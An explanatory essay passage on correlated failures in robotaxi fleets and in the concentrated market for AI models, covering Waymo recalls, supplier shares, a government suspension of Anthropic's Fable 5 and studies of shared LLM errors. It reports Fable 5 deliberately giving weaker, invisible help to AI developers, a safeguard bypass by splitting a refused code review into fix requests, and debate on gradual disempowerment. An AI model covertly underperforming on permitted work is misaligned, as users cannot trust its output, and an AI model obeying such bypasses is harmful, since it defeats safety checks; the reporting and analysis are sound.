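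The method's strength is that it pools experience from the whole fleet. Suppose a driver has a fault that appears once in a million miles. A person who drives 12,000 miles a year would take about 83 years to encounter it. A fleet of 3,000 robotaxis, each driving 50,000 miles a year, would encounter it every two or three days. The last column of the table shows how many times the fault would appear if the company needed eight weeks to repair it.

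| Who has the fault | Miles driven in a year | Average wait for the fault to show | Times it shows in eight weeks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One person | 12,000 | 83 years | 0.002 |
| 3,000 robotaxis | 150 million | 2.4 days | 23 |
| 20,000 robotaxis | 1 billion | 9 hours | 153 |

Waymo plans a fleet of 20,000, according to a headline beside Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). With that many cars, Waymo would find the fault sooner, but unless it also repaired the fault sooner, the fault would occur far more often in the meantime.

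Human drivers have different faults, so any one fault is less common. It would take 12,500 people to drive the smaller fleet's 150 million miles. If one in fifty of them, or 250 people, had the same bad habit as the robotaxis, it would cause about three incidents a year across the whole group. Probably nobody would see a pattern, and correcting one person would leave 249 others with the habit. The fleet has 23 incidents before the repair and none after it, so after about eight years its total is lower than the people's. But this assumes that the repair works and that later updates bring no new faults. If every year brought one new fault of this kind, the fleet would have 23 such incidents a year, compared with three for the people.

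### The school-bus fault

American drivers generally must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has extended its stop arm, a folding sign on its side. They must wait until the children are clear and the bus's signals are off. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped for buses but drove on too early.

Waymo explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). It had already designed its cars not to obstruct priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses, when a software release dated August 20, 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users were about to do. After the change, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus and moved off to get out of the way. This behaviour required both the existing design feature and the new predictions.

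The release reached most of the fleet in mid-September. On September 22 a Waymo car slowed to five miles an hour for a school bus, then passed it before the stop arm had folded back. Waymo's monitoring detected the event, which the company later identified as the first known case. In October its engineers investigated a rise in such events and found the cause. On October 30 the company decided to send a correction ahead of its normal schedule, and between November 5 and 17 it updated all 3,067 affected vehicles. Waymo knew of 12 police citations for the fault, all from September 25 to November 14, and of no collisions.

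These figures resemble the invented example. In October 2025 NHTSA estimated that Waymo's cars drove about two million miles a week, so the 12 citations came over roughly 14 million miles, or about one per 1.2 million miles. A person driving 12,000 miles a year would take 100 years to drive that far. The true rate of violations was higher, since some events, including the first, did not lead to a citation.

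Waymo found and replaced the faulty software in eight weeks. After the corn blight, seed companies could not produce enough resistant seed for everyone until 1972. Waymo also owned every vehicle, so unlike an ordinary carmaker, it did not have to persuade thousands of owners to visit a dealer. Every car already had the new software by the time Waymo filed the recall in December.

### Violations after the repair

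The Austin school district told NHTSA about five more violations in November that came after Waymo's updates, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*. By mid-January 2026, the district had counted 24 since the start of the school year, School Transportation News reported.

One of these, on January 12, had a different cause. The National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), reconstructs it from video. A Waymo car with nobody inside was the first vehicle to stop for a bus picking up children in Austin. Three passenger vehicles drove past the bus. The Waymo car prompted a remote assistance worker in Michigan to say whether this was a school bus with active signals. A fourth vehicle went past, and then the worker answered "No". The Waymo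 car passed the bus, whose stop arms were still out, and the vehicle behind it did the same, but there was no crash.

The software had stopped the car and requested help, but a remote worker gave it the wrong answer, which the November update could not have prevented. The whole fleet shares these workers, so the company has to correct their training and the questions its cars send them as well as its code. The other five vehicles that passed the bus were ordinary traffic, which suggests that human drivers don't have a perfect record around school buses either.

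On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a formal query, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the repair was adequate. Bot Mutiny's summary of the filing, *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after November 17, 2025, when Waymo finished the update. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

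Most of the incidents came after the repair, but the rate per mile could still have dropped, because the faulty release was on the road for only about three months and the period after the repair was much longer. Outsiders cannot work out the rate because NHTSA kept the total confidential. The later incidents do show that the update did not end the problem. If Waymo's statement about citations is right, the most important improvement may have come months after the recall.

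### Closed freeways

Cars with identical software can also fail on the same day. On April 11, 2026, a Waymo car in Phoenix drove past freeway ramp closure signs and into a construction zone, and on April 19, five more in the city made the same kind of mistake. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars responded to planned closures. On May 18, seven of its cars drove between cones into lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area.

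Waymo again restricted freeway driving, this time until it had found the causes. It wrote in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) that the software had given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, had failed to recognize the construction zone, or both. Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles and began updating them on June 16. It began returning to freeways on June 25 and finished the updates by June 29. The new software was better at recognizing construction zones, gave them more priority, and slowed the car when it might be in one.

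The mistakes returned in the autumn, when Waymo recorded eight more incidents in closed freeway lanes between October 1 and November 6. On November 6 it updated its software to reduce the cars' exposure to such lanes, but three days later three cars entered lanes closed off by cones, according to *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). The next day another car drove briefly onto the shoulder, trying to overtake police holding back traffic.

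California's Department of Motor Vehicles then barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. The department found "an imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars kept entering zones where people were working (quoted in Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Waymo withdrew from freeways nationwide and recalled 4,488 vehicles, apparently its entire driverless fleet. As of November 30, the company had no final remedy. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents.

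The June recall had covered only vehicles with the fifth generation of Waymo's driving system. The vehicles outside the recall could not drive on freeways without a human driver, so their exclusion did not show that the newer, sixth generation was safe in construction zones. The autumn incidents involved both generations. Two versions of a system from one company may share the relevant weakness, just as corn hybrids with different nuclear genes shared a cytoplasm.

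The school-bus diagnosis was also more precise than the freeway one. Waymo could identify the release that had made its cars move off too early and explain how it did so, but it described the freeway fault only in general terms. Road crews can close a lane in many ways, with different signs, cones, lighting and traffic. Even if the cars got better at recognizing the closures they met in April and May, they might not recognize the next one. Without a fuller account of the autumn incidents, it is hard to tell whether the June repair failed or the cars met a new problem.

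### Withdrawing before anyone finds the cause

An operator can sometimes reduce a danger without diagnosing its cause. On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car on a 40-mile-an-hour road detected floodwater that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and kept going. The same day, Waymo changed its maps and weather rules to keep all 3,791 of its driverless vehicles away from faster roads when floods were likely. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) lists this change as an interim remedy, with the final one still in development in May.

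One failure changed the behaviour of thousands of cars within a day, and nobody had to work out why the software had driven into the water. Human drivers could not respond like this, because most would never hear about the first failure, and many who did would assume they could judge the next flood better.

Waymo took a similar measure in November when it withdrew from freeways. Withdrawing removes the danger as long as the company can describe the conditions to avoid. But it gives up a useful service, and the cars no longer collect new evidence about the hard situation. The company has to learn from old records, simulation, or test drives with a person at the wheel.

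An operator can also remove a fault without diagnosing it by going back to an earlier release. Waymo's school-bus behaviour appeared only with the August release, so reverting to the previous version would have removed it. Reverting would also have lost any improvements in the new release, and it cannot fix a fault that every earlier version shares.

### The crash record

Waymo's overall record is much better than this list of recalls suggests. Rivers cites the company's figure of 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said in December 2025 that it had a twelfth as many injury crashes involving pedestrians as human drivers.

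These are Waymo's own analyses, and they depend on which human drivers it chose for comparison, but the gap is too large for a modest bias to explain. Waymo's cars would have five serious crashes where human drivers would have 100. If Waymo had overstated the human rate by 50%, the correct human figure would be about 67, and its cars would still have over 90% fewer serious crashes.

The figures also include any serious crashes that the shared faults caused during the period covered. A fleet can therefore repeat one mistake many times and still hurt fewer people than human drivers with varied faults. Variety among human drivers would be safer only if the fleet's correlated failures were bad enough to outweigh this difference.

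The record counts only crashes, so it omits a car that passes a stopped school bus without hitting anyone. It is also a poor measure of rare disasters. American traffic kills a little more than one person per 100 million miles. Waymo's cars passed 100 million miles in July 2025, according to NHTSA, and at two million miles a week they would take almost a year to drive another 100 million. At the human rate, each of those stretches would include only about one death, too few for a reliable comparison. A fault that appears only in an earthquake could exist in every car without having affected the figures.

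### What the method depends on

A fleet can learn from a failure only after someone recognizes it. This is easy when a car hits something, but harder when the software classifies a mistake as courteous driving, as the school-bus software did. Waymo's monitoring found the first known case, but much of the pressure to correct the fault came from people outside the company.

A media report prompted the federal investigation that opened on October 17, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). In Atlanta on September 22, a Waymo car had stopped for a school bus, then driven around the front of it and past children who were getting off. NHTSA reasoned that because the fleet drove two million miles a week, there had probably been similar incidents. The Austin and Atlanta school districts reported violations to local police, who issued citations, according to Education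 Week (2026). The Los Angeles district had no documented violations, which could mean that none happened there or that nobody recorded them.

The company also needs a reason to act. The children at risk from the school-bus fault were not Waymo's customers, and passengers were unlikely to stop riding because of it. Austin's police fined the company $300 a violation, so fines for all 24 violations would have totaled only $7,200. Market selection depends on mistakes costing a firm money, and this one cost Waymo almost nothing until schools and regulators took it up.

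Those outsiders had very different powers. Austin's school district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while children travelled to and from school. The Texas Tribune (2026) reports that company officials at first disputed the danger and refused. The district could publish its count and send videos, but it could not make Waymo stop. On November 24, Topka (2025), the head of NHTSA's defects office, asked in *School Bus Follow Up Austin* whether the company had paused as the district wanted, had a fix, and would file a recall. Less than two weeks later Waymo announced the recall, but it still declined to pause. California's regulator had the strongest power and used it a year later to ban the cars from freeways.

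Pickford, a school police official in Austin, told The Texas Tribune that human drivers tend not to reoffend after a ticket, but that "the Waymos were not learning". He was right that a ticket did not change how the ticketed car drove. But the comparison is hard on Waymo because it treats a fleet that drives millions of miles a week as if it were one person. Ticketing a human corrects only that driver. The better complaint is that dozens of separate warnings all went to one company, which could decide how seriously to take them.

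Even a visible fault with a known cause may do harm that no update can reverse. Most of the incidents in these recalls ended without a collision, so the company could learn from them with little harm. But a second recall in November 2026, for cars that did not respond properly to hand signals, followed a collision. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), a car had obeyed an officer's directions, and then something briefly blocked its view of the officer. Waymo finished that repair on November 6.

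In the invented example, suppose that one in every hundred occurrences of the fault kills somebody. During an eight-week repair, the fleet of 3,000 would cause an average of 0.23 deaths and the fleet of 20,000 would cause 1.5. To match the smaller fleet's average, the larger fleet's operator would have to finish the repair in a little over eight days. A repair method that is fast enough for a small fleet may therefore be too slow for a larger one, even if the software is no worse.

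### Staged releases

Operators can limit this danger by releasing new software in stages. They install it on a few cars first, compare those cars with the rest, and continue only if nothing seems wrong. For a short time the fleet has two variants, which allows ordinary trial and selection. If the cars with the new version do worse, the operator can restore the old one without knowing why they did.

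A staged release catches common faults much better than rare ones. Suppose the operator of 3,000 cars tries a release on 150 of them. Those cars drive about 144,000 miles a week, so a fault that occurs once in 10,000 miles will appear about 14 times in the first week. A fault that occurs once in a million miles has only a 13% chance of appearing in that week and a 44% chance of appearing within four weeks. For a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, the operator would have to wait about 21 weeks, and even then might not recognize a pattern from a single event.

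The history of the school-bus fault fits this arithmetic. Waymo's release was dated August 20 but did not reach most of the fleet until mid-September, and the first known event came about a week later. Freeway driving had an even longer trial. According to *Self-Driving Cars on U.S. Freeways*, Waymo's cars carried employees, journalists and other guests on freeways for more than a year before paying customers could ride, and the company also tested them over millions of miles on public roads, closed courses and simulated roads. The construction-zone incidents that led to the recalls still happened after the service opened to the public.

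However, if the new version is safer overall, a longer trial keeps most passengers on the worse one for longer. An operator might reasonably release a correction for a known danger quickly and hold back a change that only makes rides smoother. Waymo took less than two weeks to install its school-bus correction across the fleet, after testing it, because the version already on the road was breaking the law.

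### Rival operators

Competing companies provide variety that lasts beyond a trial. Tesla has built its driving system around cameras, while Waymo combines cameras with radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light, so bright glare might confuse one company's cars and not the other's. But the companies could share weaknesses if they trained their software on similar situations or bought the same maps or parts.

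Splitting the cars among several companies also slows learning. If three operators each ran 1,000 of the 3,000 cars, each would encounter a one-in-a-million fault about once a week instead of every two or three days. A fault in one company's software would affect only a third of the cars, but if all three had the same fault, each would have to find it separately. Public recall reports reduce this duplicated work. Any company can read Waymo's account of the school-bus fault and check whether its own cars might also move off to clear the way.

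Selection among operators can also eliminate rivals. General Motors' Cruise competed with Waymo in San Francisco until October 2023, when a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, and General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024, which left one fewer alternative to the surviving operators.

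Human drivers are still the largest source of variety on American roads. When Waymo left the freeways in November 2026, traffic carried on and its customers could take another route or another taxi. This made it fairly easy for California to impose a ban before anyone had found a final remedy. If one company's software drove most of the cars in a city, the same ban would leave many people unable to get to work, so the regulator would have a strong reason to let a faulty fleet keep driving.

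## How few companies supply the AI models that others rely on

Unlike a robotaxi company, whose software drives only its own cars, the supplier of a general AI model can affect computer code, contracts and medical notes in thousands of other companies at once. Most of these companies rent a *foundation model*, a large model that a developer trains on broad data and others use or adapt for many tasks. They may compete and make every other choice separately, as American corn growers did, and still use the same model.

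### Who supplies the models

Three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, supply most of the models that businesses pay for. Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026), an investment firm's report on business spending, estimates that Anthropic received 55% of what companies spent on APIs, which let their own software send requests to a model, while OpenAI received 31% and Google 9%. A year earlier the shares were 40%, 27% and 21%. Spending became more concentrated, with the chance that two dollars picked at random went to the same supplier rising from about 28% to about 41%.

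Other measures put a different company first. Around the end of 2025, the investment firm a16z surveyed 100 technology chiefs at very large companies and found that OpenAI received about 56% of their spending on models. Marshall (2026), in *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*, reports an August survey that asked 162 companies which platform they mainly used to build *agents*, AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks. *OpenAI narrows gap as Anthropic's Fable 5 loses enterprise momentum* (Chang, 2026) reports that the payments company Ramp tracks what more than 70,000 American companies buy through its cards and bill payments. Begeek's *OpenAI revient sur Anthropic chez les professionnels* (2026) gives the shares from Ramp's data for May.

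| What the figure counts | Date | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Company spending on APIs (Menlo Ventures) | 2026 | 55% | 31% | 9% |
| Model spending by 100 very large companies (a16z) | End of 2025 | – | 56% | – |
| Main platform for building agents (Marshall) | August 2026 | 11% | 33% | 24% |
| American companies paying through Ramp (Begeek) | May 2026 | 41% | 39% | – |

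Menlo Ventures has invested in Anthropic and, as The Decoder points out, a16z has invested in OpenAI, so each firm's figures favour a company it partly owns. The disagreement may come partly from what each firm counted, but the difference in dates doesn't explain it, because Menlo Ventures already had Anthropic ahead in 2025. The figures aren't precise enough to settle who leads, but they all show a market with very few main suppliers. Among AI start-ups, two companies take nearly all the revenue, according to The Information's *Anthropic and OpenAI’s Share of AI Startup Revenues Rises to 89%*.

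Consumers also rely on few suppliers. In January 2026, the web-traffic firm Similarweb estimated that OpenAI's ChatGPT received almost two-thirds of visits to AI chatbot websites and Google's Gemini about a fifth. These figures exclude phone apps and the AI inside search engines, and Google was gaining share quickly, so they are only a rough guide to consumer use in late 2026.

The main alternative is an *open-weight* model, whose developer lets anyone download its weights, the numbers it learned in training. Chinese companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek publish many of the leading open-weight models. Menlo Ventures estimates that open models' share of business use rose from 11% to 19% in a year, while their share of spending stayed at 4%. If both percentages cover the same market, a given amount of use costs less than a fifth as much on an open model as on a closed one, so spending figures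 understate the variety of models that companies use.

A supplier cannot alter or withdraw model weights that a company has already downloaded. But if a thousand companies download the same weights, they all share the same faults, and the supplier cannot repair their copies for them.

### Where differences can survive

Two companies that rent the same model can still make different decisions, because several other things affect what they do with its answers.

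| Layer | Who controls it | Whether one update by the supplier can change it for everyone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weights | The supplier, or whoever holds a copy of an open-weight model | Yes for a rented model, no for a downloaded copy |
| Later training, which shapes how the model behaves | The supplier, though some customers pay to train their own version further | Yes for the standard version; a customer's own version lasts until the supplier retires the model under it |
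| Instructions and tools, such as a database the model can search | The customer, within the supplier's rules and safeguards | Only the supplier's part |
| The company's own data and aims | The customer | No, but an update can change how the model uses them |
| The person who decides | The customer | No, but people may follow the new version's advice |

Suppliers often let business customers stay on an older version of a model for a while, so an update may not reach everyone on the same day. Customers have to switch when the supplier retires that version.

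The supplier's safeguards can also be invisible. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it wrote in the documentation that the model would give less effective help to people developing advanced language models, and that these limits "will not be visible to the user". Ready (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, objected that ordinary software companies now train small models too, and that if Claude gave him bad advice about one of his, he could not tell whether it had made a mistake or been restricted. Anthropic expected the limits to affect only 0.03% of developers. Still, although customers can drop a bad tool without knowing why it is bad, they have to realise that the tool is at fault. A developer who gets deliberately weakened advice may blame a good idea and abandon it.

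In an invented example of how the layers work together, two pharmacy chains, Northside and Southside, rent the same model to check prescriptions for dangerous drug combinations. Northside uses the standard version, gives it only the prescription, and dispenses the drugs unless the model flags a danger. Southside has trained its version further on its pharmacists' past decisions. It also connects the model to a drug database, gives it each patient's kidney test results, instructs it to flag any doubtful prescription, and has a pharmacist read every prescription.

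Out of 1,000 dangerous prescriptions, the standard model misses 100, and Northside dispenses all 100. Southside's other layers catch 80 of those, so it dispenses 20. Northside could copy Southside's routine and cut its mistakes by four-fifths without finding out why the model fails. Southside could not learn from Northside how to catch the remaining 20, because Northside misses them too.

Then the supplier releases an update with a fault that triples the model's misses. If Southside's other layers still catch four in five, Northside's mistakes rise from 100 to 300 and Southside's from 20 to 60, although neither chain has changed anything. If Southside had rented an unrelated model, its mistakes would have stayed at 20, and anyone comparing the two chains could have identified Northside's supplier as the likely source. Southside's other layers make it much safer, but it still depends on the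 supplier. Those layers may also weaken with time, since a pharmacist who nearly always finds the model right may stop reading so carefully.

### Eighteen days without two models

An AI model can suddenly become unavailable, as happened in June 2026 after a US government order. Anthropic had released Fable 5, a limited version of its more advanced Mythos 5, which it offered to few customers because of cybersecurity fears. Digital Journal's *Anthropic cuts access to AI models over US 'national security' order* (2026) reports that three days after the launch, the company received an order barring all foreign nationals from both models. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the order came from the Commerce Department.

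According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, and covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. To comply, the company disabled both models for everyone. *Total Recall*, an analysis by the research firm Forrester, suggests that Anthropic might have kept them running for Americans if it had been able to check its users' citizenship.

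The letter did not explain the security concern, but Anthropic understood that somebody had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Forrester cites the security expert Katie Moussouris, who said that the model had refused to review some code for security issues, but that asking it to fix the code could produce the same result in several steps. Anthropic replied that the flaws the model found this way were minor, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them too.

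If Anthropic was right, the government removed one model but the same capability remained available from Anthropic's rivals. The company also argued that no supplier could make its safeguards perfect, and that applying the same standard to all suppliers would essentially halt new releases. Having several suppliers gives customers little protection against a ban if they all share the weakness that triggered it.

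The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on June 30 after a review, according to *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026). Access began to return on July 1, and Fable 5 came back with new safeguards (Harvey, 2026, *Fable 5 Is Back, and Developers Are Stress-Testing It*).

Customers seem to have coped easily, but the episode was a mild test. Forrester thought substantial harm to companies unlikely, because most had not yet built Fable 5 into their products. *First Takes*, from another research firm, Gartner, also called the immediate impact limited. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic's older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available. They served as a reserve, much as the normal corn lines had in 1970, but customers who went back to them still depended on Anthropic. An order against all of Anthropic's models, a year after companies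 had built their work around them, would have been a much harder test.

Some politicians took the withdrawal as a warning about dependence. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said that "it is never a good idea to have one option", according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026). Forrester advised American companies against simply moving to a European or Chinese supplier, which would expose them to another government's decisions. It recommended preparing a second model and testing it before an emergency. This takes work because models behave differently, and a company may have to redesign its system around the replacement. Those differences are also part of a second supplier's value, because models that gave the same answers would be easy to switch between but would not protect a customer from their shared mistakes.

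Evidence on how readily companies switch suppliers in ordinary times is mixed. In mid-2025, only 11% of teams had changed supplier in the past year, while 66% had moved to a newer model from the same supplier, according to The National Law Review's *Enterprise LLM Spend Reaches $8.4B as Anthropic Overtakes OpenAI*. A year later, Begeek interpreted Ramp's data as showing that companies switched easily when performance, prices or data rules gave them a reason.

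Suppliers' shares can change a lot without much switching, because the market is growing so fast. Menlo Ventures estimates that business spending on AI rose from $33 billion to $177 billion in a year. If API spending grew at the same rate, Google's API sales more than doubled while its share fell by more than half. eMarketer's *OpenAI leads, Anthropic surges as enterprise AI shifts to multi-model reality* notes that many large companies also use Anthropic's models alongside OpenAI's. These companies can send new work to either supplier without dropping the other. Customers can therefore reward a better model quickly, even if moving an established system is slow.

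### When competition rewards the wrong thing

Southside's extra pharmacists cost money, so Northside could charge less and take its customers. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) expect this kind of pressure throughout the economy. AI can work without rest, and a company can copy it for the price of computing power, whereas a human expert takes years to train. They think companies that keep strict human oversight will lose to those that hand decisions to AI, and that governments will face similar pressure from rival states.

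They worry mainly about what will then decide which institutions survive. People influence economies and governments by shopping and voting, but Kulveit and colleagues think these institutions' need for people's work has mattered more. A government that relies on its citizens for taxes and soldiers has a reason to keep them educated and reasonably content. A belief that ruins the communities that hold it tends to disappear with them. If AI did the work, paid the taxes and spread the beliefs, institutions could neglect people and still prosper. People might eventually lose nearly all influence over them, even if no AI system ever tried to seize power.

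None of the paper's six core claims depends on how many models exist or how similar they are, though according to one, the danger grows if the economy, culture and the state go wrong together. The process the paper describes could happen in a market with thousands of different models. Variety might even speed it up, since selection works faster when variants differ more, regardless of which traits are selected. A more varied supply of models would help against shared faults, but it would not give companies a reason to keep people in charge.

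*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a reply whose author calls it rough notes, accepts that beliefs harmful to people could spread more freely once AI does the work, but disputes the economic part of the argument. If wages disappear, income goes to the owners of capital, who are human, and governments can tax whatever AI systems earn. The author argues that a few people might end up with most of the wealth and power, but that everyone would probably lose control only if the AI systems were *misaligned*, meaning they pursued aims their owners did not share. The author guesses that disempowerment of everyone without misalignment is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

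The reply also treats the small number of AI companies as an advantage. Only a few dozen people lead the main companies and governments, so they could agree to stop a race that was about to ruin them all, especially if truthful AI advisers warned them. The author's attempt at the most plausible case for the opposite view involves about twenty leading developers and hundreds of companies adapting their models, because so many competitors would find it harder to hold back.

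This argument is good for dangers that somebody has recognised, but weaker for mistakes that nobody has diagnosed, because the leaders would depend on their advisers to notice them. If all the advisers had the same blind spot, the leaders could easily agree with one another and still get no warning. The same difficulty applies to the reply's other suggestion, that people could respond to the problem as it emerged. Its claim that handing decisions to aligned AI could be good for people is more persuasive, since human decision-makers are often selfish or incompetent, but an AI system with good aims can still be mistaken about facts.

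### Why a few good models may be better than many weak ones

Customers also have a good reason to choose the same few suppliers. Training a model costs roughly the same whether a thousand people use it or a billion, so a supplier with more customers can spend more on training and still charge each of them less. Safety testing has similar economies of scale. Anthropic says that internal and outside testers tested Fable 5's safeguards for thousands of hours before its release. Ten small developers would each have to repeat much of that work or do less of it.

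Businesses seem to pay for quality. Menlo Ventures found that the leading developers' share of business AI spending rose from 50% to 69% in a year. According to TechRadar's *Anthropic is the 'Apple of AI'*, Anthropic earned the most from its models in July 2026 although it charged more than its competitors. Each customer weighs its own costs and mistakes, but has little reason to count the risk it adds for everyone else by joining the most popular supplier. Seed companies faced the same incentive when they adopted the Texas cytoplasm.

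A market of $177 billion a year is large enough to fund several expensive models, so economies of scale do not require a single supplier, but they do make each additional model costly. Suppose the industry can train either one large model that gets 5% of questions wrong or, for the same money, ten smaller ones that each get 10% wrong. Someone who consults only one model should choose the large one.

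Someone who consults several models could do better with an *ensemble*, which combines their answers into one decision. If three of the smaller models make their mistakes independently, a majority of them is wrong only 2.8% of the time, less often than the large model. But suppose all three get the same 5% of questions wrong and make the rest of their mistakes independently. Each model is still wrong 10% of the time, but the majority is now wrong 5.8% of the time. The large model is then the better choice, even before counting the cost of running three models instead of one.

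## How often different language models make the same mistakes

A second supplier protects a customer only if the two suppliers' models tend to fail on different occasions. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google train their models separately, but they all use large parts of the public internet and similar methods, so their models could share weaknesses. Researchers test for this by giving many models the same questions and counting how often they get the same ones wrong.

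### Whether shared parts cause shared failures

In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) proposed that AI systems fail the same people more often when they share training data or a base model. They called this the *component-sharing hypothesis*. To measure how often systems fail the same people, they divided the fraction of people whom every system failed by the fraction expected if the failures were unrelated. For example, if three systems each fail 20% of people and their failures are unrelated, all three should fail the same 0.8% of people. If all three fail the same 2.4%, the ratio is 3.

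The researchers trained simple models to predict different things about the same people, such as whether someone in US census records had a job or health insurance. The models learned either from the same records or from separate records drawn from the same source. Error rates were nearly identical in both cases, but, as expected, the models that shared records generally failed the same people more often. Accuracy alone would not have revealed this difference, just as ordinary corn yields before 1970 did not reveal the shared cytoplasm.

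Tests of whether a shared base model leads to shared mistakes gave mixed results. In one test, two models predicted from photographs of celebrities whether the person was wearing earrings or a necklace. They failed on the same people most often when the researchers trained them from scratch, and less often when the researchers built both on CLIP, an existing image model. The researchers had hypothesized the opposite. They suspected that the models trained from scratch had picked up quirks of the one photo collection, while CLIP had also learned from a much larger one.

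In the language tests, systems built on the same base model made the same mistakes most often when developers left that model unchanged and only added a simple classifier on top. Retraining the whole base model reduced the overlap, and retraining less than 0.1% of its parameters worked about as well. Customers who slightly adapt a rented model may therefore gain some variety, although these experiments used much smaller models than companies rent today.

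### The same wrong answer

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models that companies had already released, using their answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. Stanford University runs one of these (Helm), and Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models, runs the other. For each pair of models, the study took only the questions that both got wrong and counted how often they chose the same wrong answer. Including other questions would make two good models look alike simply because both are usually right.

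| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer when both err | Expected from random choice among wrong answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Every pair of models on the Hugging Face leaderboard and 97.5% of pairs on Helm agreed more often than random choice would predict. In the most surprising case, a Google model and one from a company called Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. A customer who had chosen these two as independent suppliers would have gotten nearly the same mistakes from both.

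In a third test, 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions in 1,800 pairings. The researchers rated 450 of the pairings themselves and counted any difference between a model's rating and theirs as an error. They estimated that the errors of two models of average accuracy from different companies have a correlation of about 0.65. Some of that correlation may come from the human ratings, because an unusual human rating makes every model look wrong in the same direction.

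Models from the same company or with the same basic design made more similar mistakes. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. On Helm, two models of average accuracy from different companies gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time when both erred. If both are one standard deviation more accurate, the estimate rises to 74%, while sharing a company adds only 2 percentage points. On Hugging Face, the same rise in accuracy adds 5 points, a shared company almost 7 and a shared design almost 8.

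This does not mean that better models fail together more often overall, because they also make fewer mistakes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, separate the two effects with a standard formula. If two models have error rates *p* and *q*, and their errors have correlation *r*, then

chance that both are wrong = *pq* + *r* × √(*p*(1 − *p*) × *q*(1 − *q*)).

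Two models that each err on 30% of questions, with a correlation of 0.3 between their errors, are both wrong on about 15% of questions. If two better models each err on 10% and the correlation is 0.6, both are wrong on only 6.4%. The customer is safer with the better pair, but those models are weaker checks on each other, because when one is wrong, the other is also wrong 64% of the time, compared with 51% for the less accurate pair.

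### Three forecasters worth little more than one

Forecasts allow a more direct estimate of how many independent opinions several models provide. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, took 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting website Metaculus whose answers became known between 2019 and 2025. He asked three older models, OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, for the probability of each event. A forecast's error was the probability minus the outcome, where the outcome was 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not.

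The errors of GPT-4o and Claude had a correlation of 0.82, and those of the other two pairs 0.75 and 0.74, for an average of 0.77. Some of the models had probably seen some of the outcomes in training, so Spiro repeated the calculation without the 154 most suspicious questions. The average was then 0.78.

The effective number of forecasters is 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.77), or about 1.2. Spiro gives about 1.3, which is the formula's upper limit for any number of models with this correlation. The formula assumes equal variances and equal correlations, which is roughly true here if the user takes a plain average of the forecasts. But a correlation doesn't measure how far the models err in the same direction on average. All three overestimated the chance of "yes" by 7 to 14 percentage points, and averaging their forecasts would still leave an overestimate of about 11 points.

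Luck raises the correlation between forecasters' errors. Suppose an event has a 30% chance of happening, two perfect forecasters both say 30%, and it happens. Each has an error of −0.7 (forecast minus outcome). If they agree like this on every question, their errors correlate perfectly although neither has made a mistake.

The human forecasts on Metaculus allow a rough correction for bad luck that nobody could have avoided. Combined, they had an average squared error of 0.084, compared with about 0.175 for the models. If bad luck caused all of the humans' error, then it caused at most 0.084 of the models' error. Subtracting that amount from both the models' error variance and the part of it that they share leaves a correlation of about 0.5. Three models would then still be worth only about 1.5 independent ones, compared with 1.2 without the correction.

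Spiro also looked for signs that people began copying the models after OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022. On 179 questions open at the time, he compared the crowd's last forecast before that month with its first forecast after January 2023. The crowd had moved towards the models' forecasts, but also towards what eventually happened. Once Spiro allowed for this, he found no clear sign of copying.

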